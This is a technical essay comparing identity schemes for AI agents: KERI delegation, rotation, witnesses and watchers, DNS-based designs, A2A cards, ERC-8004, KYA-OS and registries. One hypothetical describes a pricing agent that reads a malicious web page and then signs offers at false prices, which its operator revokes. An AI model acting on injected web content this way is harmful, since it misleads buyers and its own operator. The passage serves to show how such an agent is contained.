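In Trust over IP's example, Ean is the parent of Fay. Fay's inception event has an extra field, di, that contains Ean's identifier. The hash that forms Fay's identifier covers this field, so nobody can later assign Fay to a different parent. Ean then adds an interaction event with a seal containing Fay's identifier, the number 0 and the hash of Fay's inception event. Anyone checking Fay's identifier must find this seal in Ean's log before accepting the identifier. When Fay changes keys, Ean has to add another seal.

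Trust over IP calls this cooperative delegation because both sides take part. Rotating Fay's keys requires both Fay's reserve keys and Ean's approval, so a thief who steals only Fay's reserve keys or only Ean's signing keys can't do it.

Fay may be able to recover even if a thief copies Fay's reserve keys and tricks Ean's software into approving a rotation. Fay still has those keys and can sign a different rotation with the same number. If Ean approves Fay's rotation later than the thief's, it replaces the thief's. An undelegated identifier can't be recovered this way.

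Fay has to act before Ean approves a second rotation for the thief. The thief's first rotation commits to reserve keys that only the thief holds, and the rules let Fay displace only the most recent rotation. If Ean also has a parent, that parent may be able to help. WebOfTrust's *nested cooperative delegated identifiers*, an entry in an online glossary of KERI terms, explains that the recovery rules can apply through several levels of delegation.

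GLEIF allows weaker protection for the reserve keys of delegated identifiers because the parent may be able to help with recovery if those keys are lost or stolen. This reason is weaker for loss, because a recovery rotation needs signatures from the reserve keys. If Fay has lost the only copies, Ean's approval as the parent is not enough. Fay would need a backup or a threshold that the remaining keys can meet.

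The parent's approval is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) requires a live session to approve the companies that issue credentials on its behalf. If the session is a video meeting, participants may not use filters or avatars. An AI agent that creates sub-agents many times an hour would have to approve them automatically. Trust over IP advises against automatically approving a rotation that replaces too many of a sub-agent's witnesses, since this may indicate theft. It also advises parents to accept requests only through a protected channel.

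### Can a parent revoke a sub-agent?

Trust over IP's specification describes a delegate's signing authority as revocable, as does the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *KID0007*, an earlier commentary on delegation. But the specification also requires the delegate's reserve keys for every rotation. If Fay, the delegate, holds those keys and refuses to use them, Ean, the delegator, can't replace Fay's current signing keys. Ean can refuse to approve new keys, but that doesn't stop Fay from signing with the old ones.

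One way around this is for the parent's operator to hold the sub-agent's reserve keys, which combines delegation with custodial rotation. The other is to use a verifiable credential, a signed statement by an issuer about the holder of an identifier. The parent issues a credential that authorises the sub-agent to do its work, then revokes it when necessary. GLEIF revokes credentials to end the authority of companies it has approved. The sub-agent's keys remain valid after the credential is revoked, so revocation affects only those who check the credential as well as the signature.

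Now suppose that A is an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents. It has the private key for A₂, and its operator keeps the one for A₃ offline. The orchestrator wants a pricing agent to make offers and a delivery agent to arrange shipping. The process goes like this:

1. Each sub-agent generates its own signing key. The operator generates a reserve key for each and supplies only the hash.
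2. Each sub-agent's software writes an inception event with A's identifier in the di field and signs it.
3. The orchestrator checks both events and adds event 3 to A's log, an interaction event with a seal for each sub-agent.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation points out that a single event can approve several delegations. An orchestrator with a hundred sub-agents could therefore approve all their delegations at once, though each sub-agent would still need its own log.

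The orchestrator should also check that both inception events include a setting called "Do-Not-Delegate". Without it, the pricing agent could approve sub-agents in its own log without the orchestrator's consent.

When the pricing agent sends an offer, the buyer's agent hashes the pricing agent's inception event to check its identifier and finds A's identifier in that event. It then finds the matching seal in event 3 of A's log and verifies the offer with the pricing agent's current key. It now knows that the offer came from whoever holds that key and that A approved the identifier. An offer from the delivery agent would have a different identifier and key. The "Delegate-Is-Delegator" setting in Ean's log lets others treat a delegate as if it were the parent, which is convenient when many agents do the same work. Their signatures remain distinct, so an investigator could still tell the delegates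 apart later.

Suppose the pricing agent has sealed five genuine offers as events 1 to 5 of its log. It then reads a malicious web page and seals two offers at false prices, as events 6 and 7. To revoke the agent, the operator writes a rotation, also numbered 6, that reveals the reserve key and leaves the list of next keys empty, and signs it with that key. The orchestrator approves the rotation with a seal in event 4 of A's log.

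The rotation moves the two false offers to a disputed branch and leaves the five genuine ones in place. The pricing agent's signing key is no longer current. According to WebOfTrust, KERI has no separate operation for revoking keys, so a controller revokes them by rotating to a null key. KERIpy's *getting started*, the guide to a Python implementation of KERI, says this effectively abandons the identifier. No further events can enter the pricing agent's log, and the operator can destroy the reserve key. The delivery agent's log and keys are unaffected.

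If a thief had instead stolen the orchestrator's signing key and used it to approve their own sub-agent, A's operator could use A₃ to displace the interaction event containing the approval. The thief's sub-agent would then have no valid seal in A's log.

A buyer's agent with an old copy of the pricing agent's log would still accept its signatures. The revocation takes effect for each buyer only when that buyer's agent receives the new events.

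## What stops a key holder from showing different histories to different parties?

Buyers' agents learn about key changes only from the events they receive, so a dishonest operator can send different events to different buyers. Suppose a school and a hospital both want chairs from A. A's operator created the identifier with key A₀, published hashes of two reserve keys, X and Y, and required only one reserve signature for the next rotation. Either X or Y can therefore authorise event 1, while the other stays hidden. The operator writes both versions:

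| Event | Log sent to the school | Log sent to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0, inception | A₀ | A₀ |
| 1, rotation | X replaces A₀ | Y replaces A₀ |

Both logs pass verification. They share event 0 and therefore the identifier, each version of event 1 contains the hash of event 0, and the hash of each new key matches one listed in event 0. A single reserve key wouldn't prevent this, because the operator could write two versions of event 1 that reveal the same key but publish different hashes for the next key.

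Now A sells the school broken chairs under a warranty signed with X. The school publishes a complaint and attaches the warranty. The hospital's agent looks for X in its copy of A's log, doesn't find it, and dismisses the warranty as a forgery.

A central registry would settle the conflict, since whichever key it listed would be A's key. KERI has no such authority, so it is designed to make the conflict visible instead. If the school also attaches its copy of event 1, the hospital's agent has two conflicting versions of the same event, both validly signed, which is called duplicity. According to Trust over IP, either someone stole the keys or the controller wrote both versions, and an observer may be unable to tell which. In either case, it tells validators, the parties deciding whether to rely on a log, to stop trusting the identifier until its controller has resolved the conflict.

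### The first version stands

Everyone who keeps a copy of a log follows the rule "first seen, always seen, never unseen". They keep the first valid version of each event they receive and reject any later version, except for the recovery rotations described earlier. So A's operator can't go back to the school next month and replace X with Y.

The school's agent can enforce this without storing the whole log. Smith points out that the hash of the latest event is enough, because any change to an older event would break the chain of hashes. But an agent that keeps no memory between tasks loses even that hash. Unless its operator stores the hash somewhere else, the agent has no earlier record of A to check against when it makes a purchase.

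Each party applies the rule only to what it has seen itself. The school saw X first and the hospital saw Y first, so each will keep its own version until someone compares them.

This may be all that two parties need to deal with each other. In what Smith calls direct mode, they send each other their logs and return signed receipts, with no outside services. A could even use a separate identifier for each customer, so no second buyer would have a copy that had to match. But both parties have to be online to exchange events, and with separate identifiers A could not build a public reputation under any one of them. A seller that wants one lasting identifier needs other machines to supply its log when it is offline.

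### Witnesses and watchers

KERI uses two sets of services, witnesses and watchers, to stop a key holder from showing different histories to different parties. The controller chooses the witnesses and lists them in its log. Validators choose the watchers, which keep copies of other parties' logs.

A's operator sends each new event to every witness. The witness checks the signatures and the link to the previous event. If it hasn't received a different version with the same number, it stores the event and returns a signed receipt. A's software then passes each witness's receipt to the other witnesses. Smith calculates that this takes at most two exchanges per witness, or eight for a seller with four witnesses. A buyer's agent accepts the event only if enough witnesses have signed receipts for it.

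Witnesses also protect an honest controller whose signing key is stolen. GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Technical Requirements Part 1* (2026) recommends that witnesses require a separate login before they sign. A thief with A's key would then also have to break into several witness accounts to get an event confirmed.

Watchers work for validators rather than the key holder. They aren't tied to any one identifier, and a validator can keep its choice of watchers secret so that an attacker doesn't know which machines to target. Some watchers also store conflicting versions of a history as evidence and share them. Trust over IP calls these watchers jurors, and calls a watcher that evaluates the evidence a judge.

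### How many receipts are enough?

Suppose A has N witnesses, of which at most F are faulty, and an event needs M receipts. A faulty witness might be offline, or it might sign both versions of an event. An honest witness signs only the first version it sees.

If two versions each have M receipts, that makes 2M receipts from only N witnesses. At least 2M − N witnesses must therefore have signed both. Only faulty witnesses do that, and there are at most F of them, so the two versions can't both succeed if

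2M − N > F, which is the same as M > (N + F)/2.

M also can't be too large. The F faulty witnesses might never reply, and an honest controller must still be able to get its events confirmed, so

M ≤ N − F.

Both conditions can hold only if N is at least 3F + 1. Some examples:

| Witnesses (N) | Faulty (F) | Receipts needed (M) | Smallest overlap (2M − N) | Honest witnesses (N − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
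| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In each row, the overlap is larger than the number of faulty witnesses, so it includes at least one honest witness. Smith's white paper derives the lower limit as M ≥ (N + F + 1)/2, which is equivalent because M is a whole number. Its table of permitted values includes all three rows. Ean's log in the previous section also follows the formula, both before and after its change of witnesses.

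Suppose there are four witnesses, and the fourth is dishonest and signs whatever A's operator sends. The operator gives one version of an event to the first two witnesses and another version to the third. The fourth signs both, so the first version gets three receipts and the second gets two, and only the first is confirmed. If the fourth doesn't sign either version, neither is confirmed.

A simple majority of witnesses is not enough. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, two groups of three might share only one witness, and that one could be faulty.

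Trust over IP's specification states a looser condition than Smith's, that fewer than M witnesses are dishonest, which doesn't rule out conflicting versions. With four witnesses and a threshold M of three, two witnesses could be dishonest and sign both versions. If the two honest witnesses each saw a different version first, both versions would have three receipts.

The specification also lets the controller choose an unsafe threshold. A could list four witnesses but require only two receipts, and two pairs of honest witnesses could then confirm different versions of its history. A buyer's agent should therefore calculate for itself whether the threshold is safe. Smith allows validators to demand more receipts than the controller's threshold requires.

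The formula depends on witnesses failing independently, which they won't do if one company hosts several of them. GLEIF requires at least five witnesses for its root identifier and for the companies that issue credentials on its behalf. The number on any one web host, on any one continent or in any one jurisdiction must be below the threshold. With five witnesses and a threshold of four, one host can still run three. That host couldn't confirm an event by itself, but if it went offline, the remaining two witnesses couldn't either. If it colluded with a dishonest controller, its three witnesses could sign both versions, and each version would need only one more receipt. A stricter rule would let each host run no more than F witnesses, which is one in this case.

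### When a rotation replaces the witnesses

The derivation assumes that both versions of an event go to the same witnesses. But a rotation can change the list of witnesses, and the witnesses on the new list are the ones who have to confirm it. A's operator can name four witnesses in the school's version of event 1 and four different ones in the hospital's version. Even if all eight were honest and each signed only the version it received, both versions would have a full set of receipts.

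A thief needs stolen reserve keys to replace the witnesses in this way, but a dishonest controller doesn't need to steal anything.

Smith's remedy is to require enough receipts from the old witnesses as well as the new ones. Both versions would then need receipts from the same old witnesses, so the overlap argument would apply again. He makes this optional because, if too many of the old witnesses failed or came under an attacker's control, validators would reject the rotation meant to replace them, and the controller could never recover the identifier.

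### Is a shared ledger unnecessary?

A blockchain would prevent the school and the hospital from seeing different confirmed histories, because its participants agree on a single order for all transactions. Smith argues that KERI doesn't need this. Only A's controller can create A's key events, so only the controller can order them, and a log of keys has no account balance to spend twice. He also describes key events as idempotent, meaning that authorising a key twice has the same effect as authorising it once, whereas repeating a payment doubles the amount spent.

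Smith is right that A's key changes don't have to be ordered relative to anyone else's. This saves a lot of work, since each log can grow separately and its witnesses need only one round of agreement.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Only the owner of a Bitcoin account can sign payments from it, and the owner could number those payments just as A numbers its events. Bitcoin still needs a ledger because a dishonest owner can sign two payments that spend the same coin. A can likewise sign two conflicting rotations as event 1, which is harmful even though repeating the same rotation is not.

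More importantly, discovering a conflict late can do less harm with key rotations than with payments. If a coin was paid to two recipients and this comes to light a week later, one of them has lost money. Buyers who discover two conflicting rotations can stop using the identifier, and those who haven't yet relied on it have lost nothing. Late detection may therefore be good enough for many uses of a key log.

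This isn't enough for every use of seals, the hashes of outside data that a controller puts in its log. Suppose A has 200 chairs left and uses seals to record who has reserved them. It shows the school a version of event 2 that reserves all 200 for the school, and the hospital a version that reserves them for the hospital. Both pay deposits for the same chairs. WebOfTrust's *Q&A about KERI* acknowledges that KERI is unsuitable for applications that need a total ordering of events, such as cryptocurrencies and non-fungible tokens, which are digital items with one owner at a time. An agent that sells a limited stock seems to have much the same need.

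In Smith's KERI design, a controller can appoint a blockchain as one of its witnesses where a ledger is worthwhile and move to a different one later, so the identifier isn't tied to any particular chain. Trust over IP suggests using a ledger as a last resort to decide which of two logs came first if an attacker has compromised both the old keys and enough of the old witnesses.

### When the controller owns the witnesses

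A more basic limitation of witness receipts is that A's operator chooses the witnesses, and nothing in the protocol stops it from running all of them. It could start ten on one laptop and set the threshold to seven, as in the table. The arithmetic would be correct but useless, because F would be ten instead of three.

Trust over IP says that its witness agreement algorithm may not protect a validator from a controller that colludes with its witnesses. Protection then "MUST come from some other process under the validator's control", which means watchers. WebOfTrust makes the point more strongly, saying that "Watchers are all that matter."

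If the school's watcher and the hospital's watcher compare their copies of A's log, they will find different hashes for event 1. Each can then request the other's version and check the signatures, so neither has to trust the other, and A's operator can't plausibly claim that a watcher made up the evidence.

Smith expects this to deter most controllers, since duplicity destroys whatever value they have built up in the identifier. The deterrent is strong for a seller with two years of good reviews but weak for an operator that can abandon the identifier for a new one, and it does not return the deposits.

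An honest controller could lose its reputation in the same way if a thief used its keys to sign a conflicting event. Smith's scheme offers some protection by holding a controller accountable only for events with at least M receipts, so a forged event with fewer shouldn't count against it. This works only if the thief can't also supply the witnesses.

### Cutting a buyer off from other copies

Watchers can detect duplicity only if they receive a copy of the other version of the log, and an eclipse attack prevents this. For example, A's operator might control the hospital's network connection, or the hospital's agent might get its copy of the log only from A and check only the receipts from A's own witnesses.

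The hospital's agent would then see one consistent log with a full set of receipts, and no evidence of duplicity. Trust over IP tells an honest validator to trust the identifier in that case.

A returning customer that kept the hash of event 1 will reject a conflicting version of that event, even when it can't check with anyone else, but a new buyer has no saved hash to compare against.

GLEIF recommends that a validator with its own watchers use at least three and require two to agree. An attacker would then have to deceive two of them. But three watchers in one data centre may share a network connection, so deceiving all three might be no harder than deceiving one. Watchers run by different organisations would be safer, preferably watchers that also serve A's other customers, since these are more likely to have seen a conflicting version.

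Controllers can also make their logs harder to hide. GLEIF publishes the address of its root identifier's log on ten of its own servers across six continents, and on GitHub, LinkedIn and X. The address contains the identifier, so anyone can compare copies from several of these places, but few small sellers could publish as widely.

Trust over IP argues that isolating a validator will usually be impractical once enough watchers share logs. It is reasonable to expect such sharing, because honest controllers want their events to spread before anyone can steal the keys and write alternatives, and validators want to see the earliest version. However, the specification permits watchers to exchange what they have seen but doesn't require it, and it describes a global watcher network as something that KERI will eventually produce. Until that network exists, a buyer's protection depends on which watchers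 it has chosen and whether they exchange logs with other parties' watchers.

A buyer can also create its own evidence. Trust over IP suggests that a validator put the hash of the controller's event in an event in its own log. If the school does this, even someone who later steals all of A's keys and controls all of A's witnesses can't remove the school's signed record of which version it saw.

### Certificate logs and blockchains

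Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates, also relies on detection. Trust over IP claims that KERI has an advantage because two validly signed rotations with the same sequence number prove that something is wrong, whereas two certificates for one domain may both be legitimate, so somebody has to investigate.

The comparison is fair for certificates, but the operators of these logs could also show different entries to different people. To guard against this, each log regularly signs a hash summarising all its entries. If a log showed two parties irreconcilable lists, the signed hashes would prove it, but only if the parties compared what they had received, as they must with KERI.

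Certificate Transparency collects the certificates of a huge number of websites in a few well-known logs, so anyone checking for conflicts knows where to look. KERI's logs are scattered among witnesses that each controller picks. This avoids giving a few log operators a privileged position, but it makes conflicting copies harder to find.

A blockchain is meant to settle conflicts between histories before anyone relies on one. Smith objects that everybody has to accept the same set of machines and rules for running them, and that reaching agreement is slow and expensive. KERI lets the seller choose its witnesses and the buyer choose its watchers.

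Smith compares a controller that colludes with its witnesses to a 51% attack, in which someone with most of a blockchain's computing power rewrites its recent history. Both are detectable and destroy trust in the record. However, a 51% attack on a large blockchain requires more computing power than all the honest participants have together, while A's operator needs only its own keys and a few witnesses running on a laptop. A blockchain user can also suffer an eclipse attack, in which an attacker controls all of the user's connections to the network, but on a chain like Bitcoin's the attacker must still do a great deal of computation to produce convincing false entries.

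### Independent checks and criticism

KERI seems to have had little independent security analysis. One project, keri-lean, has proved some of KERI's properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proofs cover the hash chain that links events, the rules for updating keys, and pre-rotation. They assume the signatures and hashes are secure, as is normal for this kind of work.

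keri-lean's *Roadmap* lists witness thresholds, receipt checks, changes of witnesses and duplicity detection as "not started". One planned theorem would show that two conflicting logs can't both be valid if the witnesses are honest. As stated, it would need extra conditions, because honest witnesses can between them confirm both logs if the threshold is half of the witnesses or fewer, or if the logs name different witnesses.

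Critics often say KERI is too complicated. WebOfTrust attributes this perception to KERI being new, different from other identity systems and very broad in scope. It says the designers included only what security requires, and invites critics to name something they could remove without giving up KERI's aims. It also expects software libraries to hide most of the complexity from users.

That is a reasonable challenge to someone designing a rival protocol, but it doesn't answer the concern that programmers will make mistakes or leave parts out. The looser threshold condition in the specification suggests that even KERI's own designers can make mistakes. In another example, according to the *Roadmap*, the software that accompanies keri-lean stores the number of receipts an event needs but doesn't check it when adding events to a log, so it would accept an event with no receipts. It also keeps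 the original list of witnesses after a rotation changes the list.

That software supports a project called kelgroups, which lets groups of people govern themselves using KERI identifiers. The project keeps all its participants' logs on one central server. The server can't forge an event without a participant's keys, but it can control which valid events each participant sees.

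## What do current agent identity systems use in place of a central registry?

A buyer's agent that meets seller A for the first time has to get A's current key from somewhere. Some designs for AI agents have A send it. Others rely on the domain name system, a blockchain or a company's own directory. Four questions help in comparing them:

- Who can create an identifier?
- Where does a stranger find the current key?
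- Who can revoke the identifier, so that others stop accepting it?
- What stops working if one operator disappears?

### Keys alone, and KERI

Anyone can create a did:key identifier in a fraction of a second, without a network connection. Anyone can also read the key from the identifier itself, so the identifier doesn't stop working if an operator disappears. But nobody, including its owner, can revoke it, because others have nowhere to look for a revocation.

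KERI uses a log in place of a central registry. Anyone can create an identifier, and a stranger can fetch an agent's log from the agent's witnesses or from a watcher. Only whoever holds the reserve keys can revoke the identifier. If one witness disappears, the others can still supply the log. The log stops changing if the agent's operator disappears, and the last key then remains current indefinitely.

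The buyer's agent still needs a network address to find the log. This is usually a web address, so KERI often relies on a domain name too. The domain's owner can take the log offline but can't put a different key in it.

No AI agent system in production seems to run on KERI, although GLEIF and kelgroups use it for companies and groups of people.

### Domain names

The simplest way to tie an agent to a domain is did:web, another kind of DID. Software resolves did:web:seller-a.example by fetching a file from that website that lists A's keys. A's operator changes a key by editing the file. This is convenient, but whoever controls the website can list any key. A newer method, did:webvh, adds a hash-chained history of the file and optional pre-rotation, which makes it more like KERI.

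Duda and colleagues keep the self-certifying identifier and use domain names for most other things. In their design, an agent provider runs agents and is responsible for them, while an agent broker keeps an index of agents and what they offer. A "Trustful Mutable Store" holds each agent's key and description, and must be widely distributed, hard to tamper with and easy to update.

They consider blockchains a poor fit for the store because entries can't be changed. This objection is weak because a ledger can hold a newer entry that replaces an older one. Their first choice is the domain name system with DNSSEC, an extension in which the administrator of each part of the system signs its records. The root key authenticates the key for .com, which authenticates the keys of individual .com domains.

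Suppose agent A's provider owns the domain seller-host.example. The provider publishes one record at _agents.seller-host.example listing the identifiers of all its agents. A second record, at A's identifier followed by the provider's domain, contains A's public key, the protocol it uses and a short description. The provider can add or remove agents without asking anyone else.

If the buyer's agent repeats the hash check, a thief with stolen DNSSEC keys can't substitute another key for A's. But the thief could delete A's record or add an impostor's identifier to the provider's list. Returning customers who saved A's identifier would notice the difference, but new customers who started from the list wouldn't.

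The other version of the store uses the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a network of computers that share files and name each file by its hash. Its naming layer, IPNS, derives a name from a public key and lets the key's holder point that name at a new file. Each pointer has a sequence number, an expiry date and a signature, and the network's computers collectively store the pointers.

This version has no domain administrator, but the name still depends on one key. A's operator could put a new key in the file, but the original private key would still control the pointer, so if the operator has published pointer 42, a thief with that key can publish pointer 43. Duda and colleagues write that the expiry date enables key rotation, but it only stops people from relying on an old pointer indefinitely. This does give the design one advantage over KERI, because an abandoned identifier eventually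 stops working.

IPNS names also don't identify anyone a buyer would recognise. Duda and colleagues therefore let a provider, broker or certificate authority add its signature to A's description. Alternatively, the provider can publish A's IPNS name under its own domain, which brings back reliance on the domain name system.

A purchase under this scheme would go roughly like this:

1. The buyer's agent asks a broker for office chair sellers and learns of A.
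2. The buyer's provider and A's provider authenticate each other and negotiate a capability, a signed permission for this one job. It names both providers and both agents, and sets limits, such as 200 chairs, $30,000 and a deadline of Friday.
3. Both providers sign the capability and encrypt it so that only A can read it.
4. The buyer's agent sends it to A in a message signed with its own key. A checks all three signatures and confirms that the capability names this buyer's agent.

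A thief who steals the capability can't use it without the buyer's agent's private key. But the two agents can't transact until their providers have reached an agreement. Duda and colleagues don't expect agents to build long-term reputations of their own, and they attach trust to the providers instead. An agent without a provider therefore can't get a capability, even though anyone can calculate an identifier.

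If A's provider went out of business, A's record would disappear with the provider's domain. A could then publish the same identifier under a new provider's domain, whereas a did:web identifier would have to change. This is a benefit of combining the two approaches, though A could no longer rely on the old provider's reputation.

Duda and colleagues say their scheme needs no centralised registry. That is fair for creating identifiers, but a broker's index is a registry of sorts. If most buyers use one broker, a seller missing from its index will get few new customers. The scheme is only a proposal, and the draft expires on 28 December 2026 unless they renew it.

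Other domain-based designs do less. In *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026), a client that already knows the domain uses one record to find the agent's location and protocol. The agent's server can then prove that it holds a particular key.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets agents describe themselves and exchange tasks. Each agent has an "agent card", a file usually hosted on its operator's website that lists the agent's name, skills and network address. The operator can sign the card. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the signature protects the card's integrity but leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols.

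A signed card may contain a web address for the signing key. If the card and the key are on the same website, someone who takes over the site can replace both, and the new signature will verify. The signature helps only if the buyer's agent already knows the key or can get it from an independent source.

Signed web requests are already in use. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that is standardising cryptographic authentication for automated visitors to websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests with a scheme of this kind since 2025. Each request includes a web address where OpenAI lists its public keys. The site can use these keys to verify that the request came from OpenAI's service, but not to tell which user's agent sent it.

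### Ledgers

A blockchain can record key changes without a domain administrator. In did:ethr, a DID method for Ethereum, an ordinary account can serve as an identifier without registration because its address is a hash of a public key. The owner sends a transaction to a shared contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, only to transfer control to another key. The identifier is self-certifying at first, but after a key change, a verifier has to check the blockchain.

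ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for AI agents. Marco De Rossi, Davide Crapis, Jordan Ellis and Erik Reppel proposed it in August 2025, and contracts that follow it have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. The standard defines three registries, for identity, reputation and validation.

To register A, its operator sends a transaction to the identity contract and pays the network's fee. The contract gives A the next free number, say 4127, and records the operator's account as the owner. A's full identifier consists of the blockchain, the contract's address and this number. None of it comes from A's key, so the identifier is not self-certifying, and the buyer's agent has to read the ledger to find which account owns number 4127.

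The entry also points to a file that describes A. The file can list A's agent card, other network addresses and DIDs, and the methods A supports for establishing trust. If the file is on an ordinary website and the operator stops paying for the site, the file disappears, but the ledger entry remains with a broken link. An operator can avoid this by storing the file on IPFS, as long as somebody keeps a copy there, or on the blockchain itself, which costs more.

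A's operator can replace its key by transferring the entry to a new account, and the number stays the same. But there is no pre-rotation, so a thief with the owner's private key can transfer the entry immediately. The rightful owner can't displace that transfer, though in KERI it could displace a forged interaction event. The owner can reduce the risk by holding the entry in another contract, such as one that requires several signatures.

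The entries are non-fungible tokens, so people can sell them. If A earns a year of good reviews and its operator then sells number 4127 to a firm that ships broken chairs, the reviews stay with the number. A customer's agent can see the transfer on the ledger, but only if it was programmed to check. The transfer also clears the agent's recorded payment account, so payments don't go to the old owner by mistake. The contract accepts a new account only with that account's signature.

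The reputation registry lets customers post scores and links to further details. It rejects reviews from the account that owns the agent, but the owner can post a review from another account. In the validation registry, an agent can ask a validator of its choice to check a piece of work, and the validator records a score from 0 to 100. Both registries attach evidence to an identifier, but someone still has to decide which reviewers and validators to believe.

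Of the four tests, ERC-8004 does well on creation, since anyone who can pay the fee can register, and on survival, because thousands of computers hold the ledger. Its performance on revocation is less clear, because the owner can mark an agent inactive but an outsider with proof of fraud cannot remove it.

The number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents rely on the standard, because one operator can register thousands of entries and the contract doesn't check whether each one corresponds to a running agent.

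### KYA-OS

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) lets users choose between keys, domains and ledgers. The identity verification company Vouched developed it as MCP-I for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of conformance. The first accepts existing login systems, so the company that runs the login service is still the authority. The second requires DIDs, verifiable credentials for delegation, and a way to revoke them. The third adds audit records that can't be altered and management of an agent's whole life cycle.

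The results of the four tests therefore depend on which DID method an agent uses. With did:key, nobody can revoke the identifier, though the issuer can revoke the credential that gives the agent its authority. With did:web, the domain's owner can replace the key. An agent could meet the second level with either method.

Vouched gave a live demonstration covering delegation credentials and audit trails in April 2026, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). In other demonstrations, agents made purchases while the merchant checked which agent was acting, who the human buyer was and what the buyer had permitted. Someone has to verify the buyer's identity, which is Vouched's business. The foundation reports new members and work on prototypes, but gives no figures for agents in use.

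### The case for a registry

Supporters of registries start from a different problem. They want to know who answers for an agent, and a key can't tell them.

On 26 June 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation released a seven-part standard for connecting AI agents, one part of which covers identity codes. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes the aim as a "closed-loop system" with one identity framework for all agents. State television presented the standard as the basis for secure dealings between agents in different systems, and said that standard components would cut companies' development costs and help them launch products sooner.

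The argument that a single framework saves work seems strong. A buyer's agent that has to support did:key, did:web, KERI and ERC-8004 needs four sets of software, and each is another chance for a programmer to make a mistake. But a single framework also gives whoever administers the codes power over which agents can take part, the kind of power Smith objects to in domain names.

A milder version of the case comes from the domain name industry. Identity Digital (2026), which says it operates the world's largest portfolio of top-level domains, launched DNSid in April through its new division, Innovation Labs. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's core protocols, joined the division's advisory council in July. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, explains the reason for the project: companies want their agents to deal directly with other companies' agents,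 but have no shared way to prove who owns an agent or who is accountable for it.

*DNSid* (2026), the April version of the technical proposal, gives each agent a full domain name under a domain that the accountable party controls. Records at that name point to the agent's keys, its operational status and an append-only log of its history. The accountable party signs the records. The June version, *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026), starts from the observation that agents' work can outlast the agents.

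If a pricing agent signs a two-year supply contract and its operator shuts it down the same afternoon, the customer still needs someone to hold to the contract. A did:key identifier would be useless for finding that party, and a KERI log would help only if the customer knew which company was behind it. A domain name gives the customer somewhere to start, though the name on the registration may be false or hidden. Identity Digital has a commercial interest in tying agents to domains. Its argument may still be right, but a company that sells certificates or runs a blockchain might have reached a different conclusion.

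Drake (2026) proposes something closer to a full registry. The design copies the three tiers of the domain name business, with an authority that sets policy, operators that keep the databases, and registrars that check an agent's hardware before registering it.

Companies already have directories for their own software, and a central authority is easy to justify inside a company. An administrator who finds an agent quoting false prices wants to shut it off immediately, without needing the key holder's cooperation. A common approach uses SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs. An identity service checks certain properties of a program and then issues it a short-lived credential, which soon expires if the administrator stops renewing it. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards and related documents, and rated only the SPIFFE family as ready for production.

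Even so, most companies don't give agents identities of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. That count includes service accounts and other ordinary software, so it shows how many identities companies have to track but is a poor guide to how many agents they run.

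Company directories work less well between strangers. The buyer's company can list its own agents, but A isn't one of them. The two companies could agree to accept each other's credentials, but that is practical only for regular suppliers, not for a seller the buyer has just found. A shared directory would help, but *Who Controls Whether Your AI Agents Can Be Found*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's account of a roundtable with 25 senior figures from industry and government, notes that no central registry is comprehensive and that each one risks locking its users in.

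### The designs compared

| Design | Who can create an identifier | Where a stranger finds the key | Who can revoke it | If one operator disappears | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | Anyone | In the identifier | Nobody | No effect | In use |
| KERI | Anyone | Log held by witnesses and watchers | Holder of the reserve keys | Other witnesses supply the log | Running for companies, apparently not for agents |
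| Duda and colleagues, using domains | Anyone, but a provider has to publish it | Provider's domain | Provider, or an administrator above it | Agent moves to another provider | Draft |
| DNSid | Owner of a domain | Records at the agent's domain name | Domain owner, or an administrator above it | Name fails if the domain lapses | Draft with company backing |
| A2A card | Usually the owner of a website | Website, or a key the stranger already has | Website owner | Card goes offline | Running, with optional signatures |
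| ERC-8004 | Anyone who pays the fee | Ledger and linked file | Entry's owner | Ledger survives, linked file may not | Running |
| KYA-OS | Depends on the DID method | Depends on the DID method | Issuer can revoke the credential | Depends on the DID method | Demonstrations and prototypes |
| Company directory | Company's administrator | Company's identity service | Company's administrator | Agents can't renew credentials | Running |

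### Why an authority remains

A hash can't show which of two keys is newer, who deserves the name "Acme Chairs", or whether an agent has behaved badly enough to lose its standing. Designers who want these questions answered have to assign them to someone, usually an existing institution.

With domain names, that institution is a chain of administrators. A's operator rents seller-a.example from a registrar, a registry decides which domains exist under each ending, and IANA administers the root. Any of them could cut A off, by mistake or under a court order. If A's operator forgets to renew the name, a stranger can register it and publish new keys there. DNSid's log of the agent's history might reveal this, but a buyer's agent would have to read the log to notice.

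How much this matters depends on what the domain is used for. In did:web, whoever controls the domain decides which key is A's, so the administrators together act as a central registry. In Duda and colleagues' scheme, if a stranger repeats the hash calculation, the administrators decide only whether the stranger can find A and which company appears to back it. They have much less power in this scheme, though losing a listing could still ruin a seller.

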